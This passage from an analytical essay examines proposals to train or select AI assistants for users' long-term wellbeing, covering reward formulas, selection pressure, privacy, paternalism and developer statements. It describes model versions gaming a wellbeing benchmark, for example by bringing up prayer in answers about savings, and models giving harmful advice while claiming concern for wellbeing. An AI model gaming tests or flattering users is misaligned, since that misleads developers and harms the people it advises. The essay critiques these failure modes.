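where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. F is itself a weighted sum of six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary.

Their own safeguards show what is wrong with maximising such a sum. Suppose an assistant raises five of the six by 0.1 and lowers relational wellbeing by 0.3. With equal weights, F changes by

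(5 × 0.1 − 0.3) / 6 = +0.03,

so training would favour this assistant even before counting any profit. Ruan and colleagues would approve a system only if no kind of wellbeing fell below a threshold agreed beforehand, no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss, and the result held up under other reasonable weights. The system would also have to do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. These rules suit a decision about whether to release a model. A developer could try to build them into training as constraints, but the formula for R doesn't include them.

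### When developers select models by the test

A score can shape models even when it isn't part of the reward, because a developer may release whichever version scores best. This selection is much weaker than training. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about what scores well on the test (log₂ 8 = 3), whereas the reward model for InstructGPT scored replies to about 31,000 prompts. Selection can favor a version that already exploits a flaw in the test, but it can't develop that behavior step by step. This difference is probably the best argument for keeping wellbeing measures out of training.

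The pressure accumulates, though. Suppose a developer tests eight versions every three months, releases the highest scorer and builds the next eight from it. The best of eight is on average 1.42 SD above the group's mean. If each new group inherits the winner's score and varies as much as the last, three years of this raise the score by

12 × 1.42 = 17 SD.

Even the best of a million versions tested at once would be only about 4.9 SD above average.

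If each of these standard deviations between versions again equals 0.02 standard deviations (SD) between people, users' average score rises by 0.34 SD over the three years. If versions' effects on the score correlate at 0.3 with their effects on wellbeing, and both effects vary by the same amount, wellbeing rises by 0.10 SD. A developer who treated the rise in the score as the rise in wellbeing would overstate the benefit more than threefold. The true gain would probably be smaller than 0.10 SD, since nobody measured the correlation among versions so far from the original.

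Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark suggests what such pressure might reward. The lowest of o3's scores was 25, for how it dealt with faith when answering questions about other subjects. Raising only that score to 70 would lift the overall score from 72 to 75, which is most of the gap between first and second place. A version of the model might manage this by bringing up prayer when people asked about their savings, whether or not they were religious.

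Publishing a benchmark makes this more likely. ImpactBench's metrics and transcripts are public so that anyone can check a score. Developers can therefore also read the conversations their model failed and write training examples to correct them. This may well improve the model, but its score then partly reflects how closely the developer studied the test. Ngo's wellbeing dashboard would openly encourage optimisation by ranking AI products on what users report after each interaction, so that companies compete to improve people's wellbeing. Lehman and Ngo value benchmarks for the same competitive pressure. A public ranking has this effect only if developers try to climb it, so it's hard to see how its measures could avoid becoming targets.

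A developer can reduce the pressure by using a test only as a veto. If it rejects the lowest-scoring tenth of versions and chooses among the rest on unrelated grounds, each round raises the average score by about 0.2 SD instead of 1.42. But the expected gain in wellbeing shrinks in the same proportion, so a veto may help the developer avoid bad versions but does little to help it find good ones. If the developer chooses on commercial grounds, it may pick the most profitable version even if that version barely passes.

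### Written principles and product limits

Another approach is to tell a model how to treat people without scoring their wellbeing. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

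A model that follows principles can handle cases that a score gets wrong. For example, it can help a woman leave a husband who frightens her, even though she will then have no relationship to rate. The developer also doesn't have to survey her for years. But the developer still needs measurements to find out whether the principles work. If encouraging people to reach their own decisions leaves some anxious users more anxious, the developer will learn this only by measuring how those users are doing. A model's stated concern for users doesn't guarantee good advice either. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model gave harmful advice even as it appealed to users' wellbeing in its written reasoning.

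Others would restrict the products. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) argues that companies should stop developing most or all chatbots designed as friends or romantic partners, because they take time and motivation away from meeting people and create expectations that no human friend or partner could fulfill. VanderWeele's *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?* adds that other chatbots should regularly remind users that the chatbot isn't human and may be wrong, and that they might prefer to do something else or see someone in person.

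Product limits are attractive because a model can't game them. If a company doesn't sell artificial girlfriends, training can't make them more manipulative. But VanderWeele and Teubner say only that the long-term effects are "likely detrimental", and trials so far have had mixed results. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, but their emotional and social health was about the same with either. A ban also wouldn't cover general assistants, which many people use for company or relationship advice.

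VanderWeele and Teubner also support measurement, including flourishing benchmarks and randomised trials, and they favour training that directs people towards health, meaning and good relationships. They want assistants to send people back to friends, teachers and counsellors more often. Hilliard and colleagues' rubric could discourage this, because it gives the same minimum score to a harmful answer and to one that only defers to others. For example, a reply that only suggested a grieving man call his sister might score as low as a cruel one.

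### Paternalism and consent

An assistant that pursues someone's long-run good may override what she wants now. Laukkonen and colleagues respond by distinguishing "consented guidance", where a person authorises the assistant to help her act on her own higher-order goals, such as drinking less, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. They would also let people choose an assistant that only follows instructions.

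Consent answers much of the objection if people know what they are agreeing to. A woman in a bad marriage might readily accept an assistant "optimised for your long-term wellbeing" but hesitate over one "optimised to raise your relationship satisfaction score". Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises, and the assistant to explain its challenges and let users override them. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Users also can't consent on behalf of others, such as the girlfriend who ends up doing all the housework.

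Training on approval isn't neutral either, since an assistant that has learned to agree with people also influences what they do. But a user can usually recognise flattery more easily than a gradual change in what she expects from life. An assistant that aims at her long-run wellbeing therefore needs stricter checks that it respects her autonomy, even if its aim is better.

### The privacy cost of following people for years

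Following people for years means collecting sensitive information about their marriages, moods and health. Anderson and colleagues accept that this could encourage surveillance and ask for follow-ups that are voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They reply, fairly, that companies already optimise for engagement without any such audit, but the new data could still cause harm.

Testing needs much less of this data than training does. To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer needs to know only which version each person used and how they answered the questionnaires, and a few thousand volunteers may be enough. To train a model that predicts outcomes from conversations, the developer has to link each person's conversations to what happened later, such as what a woman said about her husband and whatever became of the marriage. It would probably need this data from far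 more people.

Developers can also protect individual answers by accepting less precise estimates. Suppose the question is whether a user is afraid of her partner. She tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A yes is then only weak evidence that she is afraid, but the developer can still estimate the share of frightened users by subtracting 0.25 from the share of yes answers and doubling the result. If the true share is 5%, the estimate needs about 17 times as many people to be as precise as direct answers would be. The loss of precision is greatest for rare harms, and the harms that people most want to keep private are often rare.

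Ruan and colleagues propose supplementing surveys with records such as healthcare use and sickness absence, because surveys are too slow for companies adopting AI quickly. People don't have to answer questions when records are used, but records can be more intrusive than surveys and are hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues note that more use of support services may mean that people are doing worse or that they can get help more easily.

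### Whether approval should remain the default

A defender of ordinary preference training can say that it produces assistants most people can use and like. An assistant that keeps asking whether someone has considered her partner's point of view would irritate many users, and some would leave. Anderson and colleagues mention that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. They reply that they would keep the default mode and only add another.

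This protects people who want help with a spreadsheet, but the problem remains for anyone who never changes the setting. The woman asking about her partner may not think she needs a coach. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants chose the sycophantic style from three options. If people choose modes the same way, those whom flattery harms most may be the least likely to switch.

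The better defence of keeping approval as the default is that no alternative has yet been shown to be good enough to replace it. Approval at least relies on the user's own judgment, and a developer can correct some of its known faults, such as rewarding flattery, without claiming to know how the user should live.

### What developers have published

OpenAI has said that it looks beyond immediate approval. In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, the company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product was useful, though this measures retention rather than wellbeing. OpenAI added that it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, and that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a boyfriend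 instead of deciding for her. In October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests for new models.

These statements, like Anthropic's constitution, set out aims, tests and rules for behaviour. They don't describe rewarding a model for how its users are doing months later. Laukkonen and colleagues' paper has co-authors at both companies, but it is a research proposal and commits neither company to anything.

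Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing alignment agendas do not make long-horizon wellbeing a target of post-training. The closest published work seems to be reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which trains models on the simulated consequences of their advice on topics such as shopping. But companies disclose little about their reward signals, so one could already be training on follow-up surveys without outsiders knowing.
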